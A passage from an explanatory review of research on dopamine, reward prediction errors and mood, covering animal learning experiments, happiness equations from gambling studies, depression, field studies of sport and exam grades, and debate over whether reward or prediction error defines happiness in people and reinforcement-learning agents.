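Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice learned in fewer trials when rewards were further apart. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and then got sugar water. One group waited about 60 seconds between trials and the other about 600. The first group needed an average of 94 trials to learn to lick after the tone, and the second needed 8.8. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

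Multiplying the number of trials by the wait between them shows how regular the pattern is:

| Wait between trials | Trials needed to learn | Approximate total wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When rewards were up to ten minutes apart, mice took about the same total time to learn, regardless of how many rewards they received in that time. This pattern did not hold when rewards were an hour apart, where it would have predicted learning after 1.3 trials.

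Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice that got six trials a day with 60-second waits learned no faster than mice that got fifty, so having fewer trials, which might leave mice less full or less bored, doesn't explain the faster learning. Keeping mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after their six trials didn't speed up their learning either. Extra tones that never led to sugar didn't slow down the mice with long waits.

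The critical interval was the one between rewards. Mice with 60-second waits needed 94 rewards to learn when every tone led to sugar, but only about 45 when half the tones did. They heard about the same number of tones in both cases, but learned twice as much from each reward when half the tones led to sugar. The type of reward also mattered. Adding two unannounced servings of chocolate milk between sugar trials raised the number of trials needed to only 12, rather than the 27 expected if all rewards counted equally.

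The retrospective model predicts this pattern because it learns the link between cue and reward only when rewards arrive. Its backward estimate has to cover the same stretch of past time as its running estimate of how common rewards are, so that the two stay consistent. If rewards are ten times rarer, each one therefore has to count ten times as much.

A temporal-difference learner can reproduce this if its learning rate rises in proportion to the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues found that this version fitted the behaviour far better than the ordinary one, but less well than the retrospective model. They consider the change ad hoc, because a temporal-difference learner updates at every moment, which gives no particular reason to scale its learning to the gaps between rewards. Still, the finding mainly concerns how much an animal learns from each error, so on its own it doesn't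 rule out that dopamine signals prediction errors.

In temporal-difference learning, the negative error at a missing reward should appear no later than the positive error at the cue. But in mice that got sugar after a tone half the time, dopamine began to respond to the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials and didn't dip at the missing reward until about 107. Burke and colleagues accept that a temporal-difference model could explain this if the mice learned that the tone predicted sugar before they learned exactly when it would come.

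### Errors about cues and actions

Dopamine also seems to help animals learn about events unrelated to reward. In 2017, Sharpe and colleagues taught rats that cue A came before cue X, with no food involved. They then presented A together with a new cue, C, before X. Rats normally learn little about C because A already predicts X. Stimulating dopamine neurons as X began prevented this blocking effect. When the rats later learned that X meant food, they also looked for food after C.

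X had no reward value during the stimulation, so the rats seem to have learned that C came before X. An artificial reward error could have given C value of its own, but *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports later experiments that found no sign of this.

Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, reached a similar conclusion by giving rats the reward before the cue, the reverse of the usual order. Silencing dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue stopped the rats from learning how the two were related.

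Stimulation experiments don't show that dopamine neurons naturally respond to such errors. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) therefore recorded dopamine in 14 rats that experienced two pairs of neutral cues: A followed by B, and C followed by D. All four cues initially produced similar rises in dopamine. The responses faded with repetition, but those to B and D faded faster and further because A and C predicted these cues.

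Novelty alone could explain some of the fading. *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* (Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues, 2022) had found that dopamine responds to new neutral cues and returns to baseline as they become familiar. To separate novelty from prediction, Costa and colleagues reversed the order of the cues in five more rats. The response to B and D had almost disappeared by then, but it returned immediately when these familiar cues came first. It also returned in another group when the researchers swapped the partners, so that A came before D and C before B.

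These errors have a size but no obvious direction, because B can be unexpected without being better or worse than expected. Costa and colleagues propose that dopamine is a general teaching signal that helps animals predict other things as well as reward. Some newer versions of the reward theory divide the error into separate channels for different features of a reward, but these versions don't predict a response to cues unrelated to reward.

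Dopamine can also signal how unexpected an animal's own action is. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) studied mice that chose a left or right port depending on whether a sound was mostly high-pitched or low-pitched. In the tail of the striatum, the region at its back end, dopamine rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recording, but barely responded to the reward.

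This rise resembled an action prediction error:

action prediction error = action taken (1 if taken) − how strongly the learner expected to take it

If a mouse expects a 50% chance that it will go left after a sound, going left produces an error of 0.5. When the expected chance rises to 90%, the error falls to 0.1. Accordingly, the dopamine response shrank as the mice learned the task, even after Greenstreet and colleagues accounted for changes in the mice's movements. The response grew again when white noise replaced the familiar sound. Unexpectedly large or small rewards had no significant effect on it.

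Stimulating dopamine in this region as the mice moved made them more likely to repeat the same choice after the same sound, but stimulating it at the outcome did not. Action prediction errors alone would strengthen any habit, good or bad, so Greenstreet and colleagues propose that the mouse first uses reward prediction errors to learn which action is rewarded, and action prediction errors then make that choice stable.

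These two signals can therefore have opposite effects. In the opening example, the reward error of −4 makes the action less likely. But the action error is positive whenever the learner wasn't certain to take that action, so it makes the action more likely whatever the reward.

### Dopamine as a learning rate or a partial teaching signal

In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023), Coddington, Lindo and Dudman argue that dopamine sets how fast animals learn. They followed mice from their first experience of a simple task and modelled their behaviour with a neural network that learned a policy directly. When they changed dopamine by calibrated amounts, the effects on the mice matched a network in which dopamine set the learning rate and didn't fit learning about value.

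The standard account is that dopamine carries the reward minus the baseline in the policy rule described earlier, while Coddington and colleagues argue that it sets the learning rate. Suppose the reward is 4 below the baseline, which pushes the policy away from the action. If dopamine sets the learning rate, adding enough to double the rate would double that push. If dopamine carries the error, adding enough to raise the error by 4 would cancel the push.

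A learning rate multiplies the error, so it can't produce learning when the error is zero. This account can therefore explain why stimulation made rats learn about a blocked cue only if some error remained when they got the sugar water they already expected. Some may have remained, since blocking is rarely perfect, but it would have had to be large enough to produce the result. According to Burke and colleagues, their own model and one based on Kutlu's work also treat dopamine as controlling the rate of learning.

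Other work keeps the prediction error but divides it into parts. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) trained 40 mice to turn a wheel depending on whether a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen. Thirty reached 70% accuracy, typically after 19 days and more than 3,000 trials.

The mice found different solutions. Some learned how to respond to a pattern on each side. Others learned to respond to a pattern on one side and made the opposite choice whenever it was absent. Each mouse's early preference for left or right choices predicted which solution it would use weeks later.

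Dopamine in the dorsolateral (upper, outer) striatum reflected these strategies. In a mouse that had learned only about the right side, dopamine rose after a pattern on the right but not after one on the left, even when the mouse chose equally accurately on both sides. Water after a left pattern still produced a large response, as if it were unexpected. A prediction error based on everything the mouse could use to predict the water would have been about the same for both sides.

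Liebana and colleagues reproduced this with a deep neural network, in which several layers of adjustable connections turn what the mouse sees into a choice. Each teaching signal updated only some of the connections. If the brain learns this way, dopamine would carry a real prediction error, but one calculated from only part of what the animal knows. A researcher who calculated the expected reward from the mouse's accuracy would get the wrong error for half the trials.

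### Where the disagreement lies

These researchers disagree mostly about whether dopamine carries a temporal-difference error and whether it carries anything else. The evidence for other signals is strong. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum tracks actions rather than rewards, and in the nucleus accumbens it also responds to unexpected neutral cues. It is less clear whether the retrospective model should replace the reward error in the nucleus accumbens. The rising dopamine response to sugar in untrained mice and the slow relearning after rewards were given without the cue are hard to explain with existing error models, but explaining Qian and colleagues' results with the retrospective model required a new assumption.

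Few critics of the account dispute that animals learn when events violate their expectations. Dudhabhate and Costa write that researchers generally agree that prediction errors drive learning, but disagree considerably about how the brain calculates them. Even the retrospective model uses errors to estimate how often events happen. In *Vijay Namboodiri and Ali Mohebi on the evolving story of dopamine's role*, Middlebrooks (2024) interviewed Namboodiri, whose laboratory developed the retrospective model. Namboodiri called temporal-difference learning easily the most successful theory of its kind in neuroscience, and said that new students need to know it far more than they need to know his own work.

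Animals may also learn about rewards without dopamine. If a lever slides out shortly before food arrives, some rats approach and bite the lever, while others go straight to where the food will appear. Both groups have learned that the lever predicts food. Namboodiri called this difference the classic example of learning that may not always need dopamine, and said no theory, including his own, had yet explained it.

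## People's moods after outcomes better or worse than expected

Most of the experiments so far can't show whether people feel prediction errors. In gambling experiments where people rate their feelings, researchers can control the reward and the expectation and see how each affects the ratings.

In *Decision Affect Theory*, Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues (1997) asked people how they felt about the results of monetary gambles. People reacted more strongly to surprising results than to expected ones, and a given result was less pleasant if the other possible result was better. A small surprising win can therefore please people more than a larger win they expected.

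Their theory adds a comparison to the worth of the outcome itself. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, a simplified version is:

feeling = outcome + (outcome − other possible outcome) × (1 − probability of the outcome)

Suppose the feeling from a win equals the amount won plus that amount times the chance of getting nothing. Winning 6 after a 10% chance then gives a feeling of 6 + 6 × 0.9 = 11.4. Winning 9 after a 90% chance gives 9 + 9 × 0.1 = 9.9, so the smaller but less expected win feels better.

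In this simplified version, the comparison equals the reward prediction error. A 10% chance of 6 has an expected value of 0.6, so winning gives an error of 5.4, the same as 6 × 0.9. The formula is therefore reward plus prediction error. For a person who expects 10 and gets 6, the total is 6 − 4 = +2, which is still pleasant but much less so than a 6 they were sure of. The match is only approximate in the full theory, which uses each person's utility for money and lets disappointment and elation differ in strength.

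### The happiness equation

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, followed people's moods over a long series of gambles. In a brain scanner, 26 volunteers made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. There were three kinds of trial:

- a certain gain, or a gamble between nothing and a larger gain
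- a certain loss, or a gamble between nothing and a larger loss
- nothing for certain, or a gamble between a gain and a loss

Volunteers who gambled waited six seconds for the result. After every two or three trials, they rated how happy they were at that moment by moving a cursor along a line. The researchers converted the cursor's position to a score from 0 to 100.

Rutledge and colleagues modelled the ratings with this equation:

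happiness after trial t = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

- w₀ is the person's baseline happiness.
- CRⱼ is the certain reward on trial j, if the person chose it.
- EVⱼ is the expected value of the gamble on trial j, if the person chose that instead.
- RPEⱼ is the prediction error, the gamble's result minus its expected value.
- w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights for how strongly each of these affects the person's mood.
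- γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. (It makes past events count less, whereas the γ in temporal-difference learning makes future rewards count less.)

Each sum runs over all the trials so far. The latest trial counts in full, the one before it counts γ times as much, and the one before that γ² times as much. The forgetting factor γ averaged 0.61, so £1 received five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of £1 received just now.

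On average, all three weights were positive, and prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values. The equation explained 47% of the variation in a typical person's ratings. Total earnings mattered much less. The volunteers started with £20 and ended with an average of £28.51, but their average happiness fell from 60 to 54, a change small enough to be due to chance.

An independent repeat of the experiment gives weights that are easy to work with. Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, tested 50 people with small amounts of money in euros. On a 100-point scale, happiness rose by an average of 14 points for each euro of certain reward, 6 for each euro of expected value and 15 for each euro of prediction error. With these weights, the equation predicts the following immediate changes:

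| Choice | Expected value | Result | Prediction error | Change in happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.60 for certain | – | €0.60 | – | +8.4 |
| Gamble: €0 or €1.20 | €0.60 | €1.20 | +€0.60 | +12.6 |
| Gamble: €0 or €1.20 | €0.60 | €0 | −€0.60 | −5.4 |
| Gamble: €0 or a loss of €1.20 | −€0.60 | €0 | +€0.60 | +5.4 |

Getting nothing lowers happiness when the alternative was a gain and raises it by the same amount when the alternative was a loss.

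In the opening example, a person expects €1 and receives €0.60. The expectation adds 6 points and the error of −€0.40 subtracts 6, so the equation puts the person exactly at their baseline. The same €0.60 would have made them 8.4 points happier if they had chosen it as a certain reward.

This prediction goes beyond the evidence, because neither experiment included a gain that was smaller than the expected value. Every gain from a gamble was better than expected, and every loss was worse. The results therefore don't directly show how people feel when a positive reward produces a negative error.

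### Expectations before and after the outcome

A high expectation makes people happier while they wait and less happy once they know the result. Rutledge and colleagues separated these effects in another experiment with 21 people. Half of the gambles ended with a message that the outcome had been added to the total, without revealing what it was. People were happier after choosing a gamble with a higher expected value, even if they never saw the result. When they did see it, a higher expected value lowered their happiness.

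With the weights above, an extra euro of expected value adds 6 points through anticipation and subtracts 15 through the prediction error, so it lowers happiness by 9 points if the result stays the same. Low expectations therefore make the wait less pleasant and help only after the result arrives.

A model by Rutledge and colleagues predicts that if an airline warns of a 50% chance of a six-hour delay and then announces a one-hour delay, the average passenger will end up happier than before the warning. The expected delay of three hours lowers the passenger's mood, but learning that the delay is two hours shorter than expected raises it by more. The researchers add that mentioning such a long delay could cause the airline other problems.

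People might also have given the happiness ratings they thought the experimenters wanted. To reduce this risk, Rutledge and colleagues put a version of the task in a smartphone game, where 18,420 anonymous, unpaid players gave more than 200,000 ratings. The three weights were positive in all 92 groups of 200 players, and errors had a larger weight than expectations in all but one group. The results were similar when the researchers used only each player's first rating.

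### How much the prediction error explains

Equations that include expectations predict mood slightly better than those that use outcomes alone. In the experiment with some hidden results, Rutledge and colleagues replaced the prediction error in their equation with the result of the gamble. The median share of variation in mood that the equation explained fell from 43% to 39%.

Vanhasbroeck and colleagues registered their main analysis in advance and confirmed the original study's main findings. The weights were positive, prediction errors had a larger weight than expectations, and the equation explained 54% of the variation. But the equation was no longer clearly the best of the nine models that the original study had compared. It was best for only 26% of the participants, while a model based on outcomes alone was best for 20%. A model with an extra term for how far the result fell short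 of the best possible one did slightly better overall.

In this experiment, the average forgetting factor was 0.81, so an event still had about 35% of its original effect five trials later. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues suggest that earlier outcomes kept more of their influence because people could see their total earnings for most of the experiment, which made the long-term consequences of their choices clearer.

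A later paper, *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, added a term for gradual drift in mood to the equation and fitted it to four datasets from gambling tasks. The equation explained between 47% and 69% of the variation in mood on average, and prediction errors again had a larger weight than expectations in all four datasets.

These percentages can make the link look stronger than it is, because the researchers fit several numbers separately to each person's ratings. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* also reports simple correlations between mood and the last three results. The average correlation with rewards was 0.08 in a lottery, 0.21 in a quiz and 0.24 in a third task. The correlations with prediction errors were lower, at 0.06, 0.14 and 0.16, and even the highest of these accounts for less than 3% of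 the variation in mood.

Mood also depends on comparisons that a standard prediction error leaves out. *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* found that rewards, prediction errors and comparisons with the option people had not chosen each contributed separately to how they felt. Someone who wins more than expected may still feel worse after learning that the other option would have paid twice as much.

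### Mood and the brain's error signals

Rutledge and colleagues also found in their scans that activity in the lower striatum during the gambles correlated with later happiness ratings. This activity depended on guaranteed rewards, expectations and prediction errors in much the same way as the ratings did.

However, a statistical test did not show that striatal activity accounted for the effect of the gambles on happiness. Striatal activity and happiness could both depend on the outcomes without one causing the other. When the volunteers saw the happiness question, striatal activity no longer correlated with their answers, but activity in the right anterior insula did. This region seems to help people notice their bodily and emotional states.

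Drugs provide a more direct test of whether dopamine affects mood. Rutledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which L-DOPA, which raises dopamine, did not affect positive mood in healthy volunteers. But Blain and Rutledge describe a later gambling experiment in which raising dopamine made small rewards increase happiness about as much as large ones did. Happiness in that experiment also depended on past prediction errors, but the drug affected only the response to rewards. Extra dopamine may therefore change how people react to particular events without making them happier in general.

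### The chance of winning and the size of the prize

A prediction error can concern how likely a win was or how much money it brought. Blain and Rutledge (2020) separated the two in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*. Their 75 volunteers repeatedly chose which of two racing cars to back. The screen showed how many points each car would earn them if it won, and these amounts changed at random. The volunteers had to learn from the results which car was more likely to win.

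This makes it possible to calculate two errors:

probability error = result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) − estimated chance of winning

reward error = points received − expected points

If a person thinks a car has an 80% chance of winning and it wins, the probability error is +0.2 whatever the prize. The reward error is 10 − 8 = +2 for a prize of 10 points and 50 − 40 = +10 for a prize of 50. Only the probability error helps the person choose in the next race, because the prizes change at random.

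Mood followed the probability error more closely than the reward error. When the same car was always the better bet, models based on probability errors explained 50% of the variation in happiness, compared with 38% for models based on reward errors. When the better car changed every 20 races, the figures were 44% and 39%. Blain and Rutledge conclude that mood depends more on learning about the world than on the rewards people receive. They expect reward size to matter for mood in tasks where people have to learn it.

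The volunteers received £10 for taking part, so they may have cared more about backing the winner than about collecting points, which would be a simpler explanation for part of this result. But they did care somewhat about points, since they often chose the less likely car when it offered a much larger prize.

The experiment also gives only limited support to the idea that expectations affect mood. A model that used only past wins and losses explained 57% of the variation when the better car stayed the same and 63% when it changed. A model that used the estimated chance of winning and the probability error explained 58% and 62%. A further comparison favoured the model with expectations when the better car stayed the same, but showed no difference between the models when it changed.

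Mood and learning also differed when the better car kept changing. People's choices came to depend more on recent races, with the learning rate rising from 0.16 to 0.47, but the forgetting factor for happiness stayed at about 0.6. If mood directly reflected what people were learning, it should also have come to depend more on recent results.

### When mood changes the next reward

If a good mood makes later rewards seem better, an unexpected win could affect learning long after the prediction error has passed. Eldar and Niv (2015) tested this with 56 people in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*. Participants first learned which of several slot machines paid 25 cents most often. Then they spun a wheel of fortune that won or lost them $7, and learned about a new set of machines.

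In the next game, people who had won on the wheel felt better by an average of 0.38 points on a scale from −5 to +5, and those who had lost felt worse by an average of 0.97. By the third game, the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

At the end, participants chose between slot machines they had played before the wheel spin and machines with similar odds they had played after it. Among those who scored high on a questionnaire linked to unstable moods, people who had won on the wheel preferred the later machines, and people who had lost preferred the earlier ones. Low scorers showed no such bias. In high scorers, the striatum also responded more strongly to the 25-cent rewards after a win on the wheel and less strongly after a loss.

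Contrast experiments with rats might suggest the opposite, since 25 cents could easily seem disappointing after a $7 win. The wheel didn't significantly change people's estimates of how often each machine paid, which suggests that it changed how much they valued a payment.

Eldar and Niv added this effect to a standard learning rule:

perceived reward = actual reward × f^mood

In the model, mood ranges from −1 to +1 and rises or falls with recent prediction errors. The parameter f sets how mood affects the perceived size of rewards. If f is 1, mood has no effect. If f is 1.2, a reward of 10 seems like 12 in the best possible mood and about 8.3 in the worst.

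Their simulated learner received the same reward of 10 every time. With f at 1, its expectation settled at 10 and its mood became steady. With f at 1.2, the first positive errors improved its mood, the better mood made the rewards seem larger, and its expectation climbed above 10. Once its mood returned to normal, the reward fell short of the expectation and its mood turned bad. The bad mood then lowered the expectation until the reward exceeded it, and the cycle repeated.

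Eldar and Niv suggest that a similar cycle could contribute to bipolar disorder, in which people have periods of unusually high and low mood. Their experiment tested only one large surprise, so it doesn't show that real moods cycle this way. They also point out that the wheel could have changed both mood and the perceived value of later rewards without one causing the other.

*Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories* describes two later wheel-of-fortune studies. Winning or losing the spin again changed people's moods, but it had no significant effect on how often they chose the better option while learning. This is compatible with Eldar and Niv's finding, because a person can learn which option pays more often even if all the payments seem a little larger.

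In *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (2016), Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues propose that this influence of mood is often useful. If an animal finds more fruit than expected on several trees, spring may be starting. A better mood would make the animal raise its expectations for all the trees more quickly, without having to visit each one many times. The same bias would mislead the animal if those trees had extra fruit for unrelated reasons.

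### Depression

Several studies have found that people with depression don't have weaker prediction error signals and that their moods don't respond differently to errors, though either difference might be expected if mood depends on prediction errors. In 2017, Rutledge and colleagues reported that people with major depression had lower baseline happiness in a gambling task that required no learning, but their error signals in the striatum were normal, and errors affected their happiness about as much as other people's.

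Blain and Rutledge also found that, among healthy volunteers, the number of depressive symptoms was unrelated to how strongly probability errors affected mood. Volunteers with more symptoms were less happy in the version of the task where the better car kept changing, but not in the stable version.

A larger study again found the clearest difference in baseline mood. Dercon, Huys and colleagues (2025), in *Common psychiatric treatments alter affective dynamics*, asked 935 people to learn which of two symbols was more often correct and to rate how happy, confident or engaged they felt. They weren't told the odds, so the researchers estimated each person's expectations from their choices. Anxiety and depression symptoms one standard deviation higher were associated with baseline happiness about 4.4 points lower on the 100-point scale. Symptoms were also related to some of the weights on recent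 events.

Among people with similar symptoms, the 130 who took antidepressants had baseline happiness about 3.5 points higher than those who did not, and their moods reflected a longer run of past events. Dercon and colleagues found little evidence that the drugs changed how strongly prediction errors affected mood. They did not assign people to take antidepressants, so other differences between the groups could explain these results.

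Other researchers have found weaker error signals in depression. *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites many brain-imaging studies in which depressed patients had weaker striatal responses to reward. It also cites studies in which depressed people learned less from good outcomes, while their learning from bad outcomes was less affected or even stronger. The 2017 result could differ because the task in that experiment gave people nothing to learn.

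Botvinick and colleagues base their explanation of these findings on the discovery that some dopamine neurons respond more steeply to positive errors and others to negative ones. They propose that depression mostly silences the neurons that respond more steeply to positive errors. Learning from the remaining neurons' signals would then make the brain's expectations too low, and these low expectations would produce a low mood. The researchers call the selective silencing the most speculative part of their theory.

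Eldar and colleagues suggest that some people with depression may learn too little from bad outcomes, so their expectations stay too high and they keep being disappointed.

The happiness equation can show where these two theories disagree. Take the earlier gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the two learners who come to expect 2.5 and 7.5 from it because they weight positive and negative errors differently. The expectation and error weights of 6 and 15 are in the ratio 2 to 5:

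| Learner's expectation | Effect of the expectation | Average error | Effect of the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 × 2.5 = +5 | +2.5 | 5 × 2.5 = +12.5 | +17.5 |
| 5 | 2 × 5 = +10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| 7.5 | 2 × 7.5 = +15 | −2.5 | 5 × −2.5 = −12.5 | +2.5 |

The pessimist is the least happy before the result, as Botvinick and colleagues' theory requires, but the happiest on average afterwards, which fits Eldar and colleagues' account better. Botvinick and colleagues cite the happiness equation as support, but they rely on its positive weight for expectations and don't discuss the larger, opposing effect of prediction errors.

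This calculation can't show which theory is right. In the gambling experiments, researchers calculated expectations from the odds on the screen, while both theories concern people whose expectations differ from the real odds. People also spend much of their lives waiting for results. And someone who expects little from an activity may not try it, and so never gets the pleasant surprise.

### Exam grades, sport and weather

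In laboratory gambling experiments, people play for small sums and researchers often ask them how happy they are. These questions may draw people's attention to feelings they would otherwise ignore. The outcomes in field studies matter more to people, but researchers have less control over what people expect.

In *Temporal dynamics of real-world emotion are more strongly linked to prediction error than outcome*, Villano, Otto and colleagues (2020) studied university students waiting for exam grades. The students forecast their grades, then reported their emotions after seeing the real ones. The difference between the grade and the forecast predicted their emotions better than the grade did. A student who forecast 90 and got 80 would tend to feel worse than one who forecast 70 and got 80.

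This is the field study closest to the gambling experiments, because it measured both expectations and feelings directly. But the researchers didn't assign the forecasts at random. Some students may deliberately forecast a low grade to protect themselves from disappointment, and these students may also react differently to grades. Students' feelings could also depend on their target grades or their friends' grades, either of which may be close to the forecast.

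In *Real-world unexpected outcomes predict city-level mood states and risk-taking behavior*, Otto and Eichstaedt (2018) estimated the daily mood of whole cities from the language of 5.2 million public Twitter posts, and compared it with local sports results and the amount of sunshine. They calculated expectations by averaging recent results and recent weather, much as the standard learning rule does, rather than asking people what they expected. Mood was better on days when teams won or the sun shone more than expected, and people spent more on lottery tickets when their city's mood was better.

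The calculated expectation may differ from what residents believed, since they could read a weather forecast or know that a star player was injured. On an unusually sunny day, people may also go outside, meet friends and post about different things, which could make their posts more positive even if nobody felt surprised. City averages also can't show whether the people who felt better were the ones who bought more lottery tickets.

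Betting markets better measure what people expect in sport. In *Family Violence and Football* (2011), Card and Dahl used bookmakers' predicted margins of victory for American professional football games and compared the results with police reports of family violence. When the home team lost a game it was expected to win by four points or more, reports of violence by men against their wives and girlfriends at home rose by about 10%. Losses in games that bookmakers expected to be close had little effect.

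Bookmakers' predictions already reflect how good the teams are, so whether the favourite wins is largely a matter of chance. A lasting difference between cities or teams is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The increase also came in a short period around the end of the game. But Card and Dahl did not measure anyone's mood. Men may have drunk more after an unexpected loss, or the loss may have started arguments between people who were already at home together.

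Unexpected wins did not reduce violence by a similar amount, as they would if positive and negative errors had equal and opposite effects. Bad surprises may affect people more strongly than good ones, or an unexpected loss may anger some viewers who would not have been violent after an expected result or an unexpected win.

The best-known field evidence about disappointment comes from Olympic medallists. In *When Less Is More*, Medvec, Madey and Gilovich (1995) showed students television footage from the 1992 Summer Olympics and asked them to rate the medallists' expressions from 1 (agony) to 10 (ecstasy). Silver medallists averaged 4.8 and bronze medallists 7.1 just after learning how they had finished. The bronze medallists also looked happier on the podium.

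Medvec and colleagues explain why bronze medallists seem happier than silver medallists by the alternative each can most easily imagine. A silver medallist thinks of winning gold, while a bronze medallist thinks of finishing fourth, without a medal. This comparison doesn't depend on what the athlete expected. A runner who expected to come tenth and won silver would have a large positive prediction error, but could still think mainly about how close the gold was.

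Silver medallists may also have expected more, because better athletes tend to win better medals. Hedgcock, Luangrath and Webster (2021) examined this possibility in *Counterfactual Thinking and Facial Expressions Among Olympic Medalists*. They used software to analyse the expressions of 413 medallists in photographs from the Summer Olympics between 2000 and 2016, and measured expectations using forecasts published in *Sports Illustrated*. Bronze medallists again looked happier than silver medallists. The results supported both explanations, that athletes compare their medal with the nearest alternative and that they compare it with what they had expected.

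A magazine's forecast may differ from an athlete's own hopes, and athletes on a podium smile partly for the cameras. In some sports, the silver medallist has also just lost a final, while the bronze medallist has just won a match for third place. These matches can't fully explain why bronze medallists looked happier than silver medallists, because Medvec and colleagues found the same difference in events without them.

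## Whether reward or prediction error makes an experience good or bad

When a learner expects 10 and gets 6, the reward is positive but the prediction error is negative. If one of these numbers determines whether the experience is good or bad, the answer depends on which one. The mood experiments don't settle the question, because people's ratings rose with both rewards and prediction errors. Researchers have defended both answers, partly because they want to know whether learning programs could have good or bad experiences.

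### Happiness as prediction error

The computer scientists Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, chose the error. They wanted a measure of happiness with four properties:

- It shouldn't matter if someone multiplies every reward by the same positive number or adds the same amount to each.
- The measure should use only information that the agent itself has.
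- It should allow comparisons between agents.
- It should match what experiments have found about human happiness.

They settled on the temporal-difference error, r + γV(next) − V(now), calculated from the agent's own estimates.

Daswani and Leike set aside whether the agent consciously feels anything. They equate pleasure with the reward itself. In their terms, the learner that gets 6 instead of 10 has some pleasure but is unhappy.

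"A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents" divides the error into a "payout", the reward minus the expected reward, and "good news", the change in what the agent expects later. In one of its examples, a passenger gets a free drink on a plane and then hears that the engines have failed. If the drink is worth 1 more than she expected and the announcement lowers the discounted value of her future by 50, her happiness under the paper's definition is −49.

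If happiness is defined as reward prediction error, an agent can be happy because it is lucky or because it expected too little. Once it knows its world perfectly, it can only be happy through luck, and Daswani and Leike prove that its average happiness is then zero. If nothing in that world happens by chance, its happiness is zero at every moment. Such an agent would be neither happy nor unhappy if it got the same reward every day, whether that reward was 10 or −10.

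The second consequence is especially hard to accept. Under Daswani and Leike's definition, someone with a constant, fully predictable toothache would have displeasure but no unhappiness. They point to studies in which people returned to roughly their usual level of happiness after winning a lottery or becoming paralysed. Their definition doesn't explain, as they concede, why this usual level differs between people. In the mood experiments, the usual level was the clearest difference between people with and without depression.

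The definition also makes happiness depend on what the agent compares its rewards with. Suppose one action gives a reward of 6 and another gives 10. A program takes each action half the time, but estimates the reward it would get by always choosing the better one. Its estimate is 10 and its average reward is 8, so its average happiness is −2. A program that behaves the same way but estimates the average reward from its actual behaviour has an average happiness of zero.

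An agent could even stay happy by never learning. If it always gets a reward of 0, but fixes its value estimates at −10 and uses a discount factor of 0.9, its happiness is 0 − 9 + 10 = +1 at every step. Daswani and Leike note that such an agent would not act sensibly.

Daswani and Leike's measure of happiness does only moderately well on their own tests. Multiplying every reward by 3 eventually triples the agent's happiness, so the sign is meaningful but the size can't be compared between agents. When they tested the measure on ratings from Rutledge's smartphone game, its average correlation with people's happiness was 0.56, compared with 0.60 for Rutledge's equation and 0.59 for a measure based on rewards alone. They call this result inconclusive. The expected reward in the game was close to zero, so the reward and the prediction error were nearly equal.

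*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) examines how an agent would behave if it chose its goals by the prediction errors it expected from them. When these errors are added up, the intermediate estimates cancel, so the expected total is the true value of a situation minus the agent's estimate of it. If a goal is worth 10 and the agent values it at 6, the expected total is 4, which makes the goal attractive. Once the agent values the goal correctly, the total is zero and the goal no longer attracts it. The agent therefore keeps looking for new goals, but it has no reason to return to a place it knows is good, so Gershman also gives some weight to ordinary value.

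Gershman cites the mood experiments as support for the idea that people value prediction errors for their own sake. His theory also predicts that people avoid information when their hopes are too high, as some people at risk of Huntington's disease do when they decline genetic tests. Such behaviour suggests that people try to avoid bad surprises, but they could do so even if rewards accounted for most of what makes life good or bad.

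### Pleasure as reward

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that people have limited ethical obligations even to present-day learning programs. He thinks pleasure comes from the reward rather than the prediction error. After training, dopamine neurons fire in bursts at the cue and no longer at the food, yet people know from experience that most of the pleasure comes from eating.

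Suppose someone unexpectedly learns that they will get a slice of cake, worth 10, one step from now. With a discount factor of 0.9, the news produces an error of +9 and the cake itself produces none. If only errors made experiences good, all the enjoyment would come with the news, and the person could give the cake away just before the first bite without missing any pleasure they would otherwise have had. (They would then have a negative error, but only because they had expected to eat it.)

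A defender of the error view could reply that nobody predicts each mouthful perfectly, so eating still brings small positive errors. That is hard to believe of someone who has eaten the same breakfast for years and still likes it. Daswani and Leike can accept the example because they also describe reward as pleasure. Their disagreement with Tomasik is then about whether reward or prediction error matters more.

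Expectations are also a problem for the reward view. If weak sugar water tastes worse to animals used to a stronger solution, as the contrast experiments suggested, the reward depends on what the animal expected.

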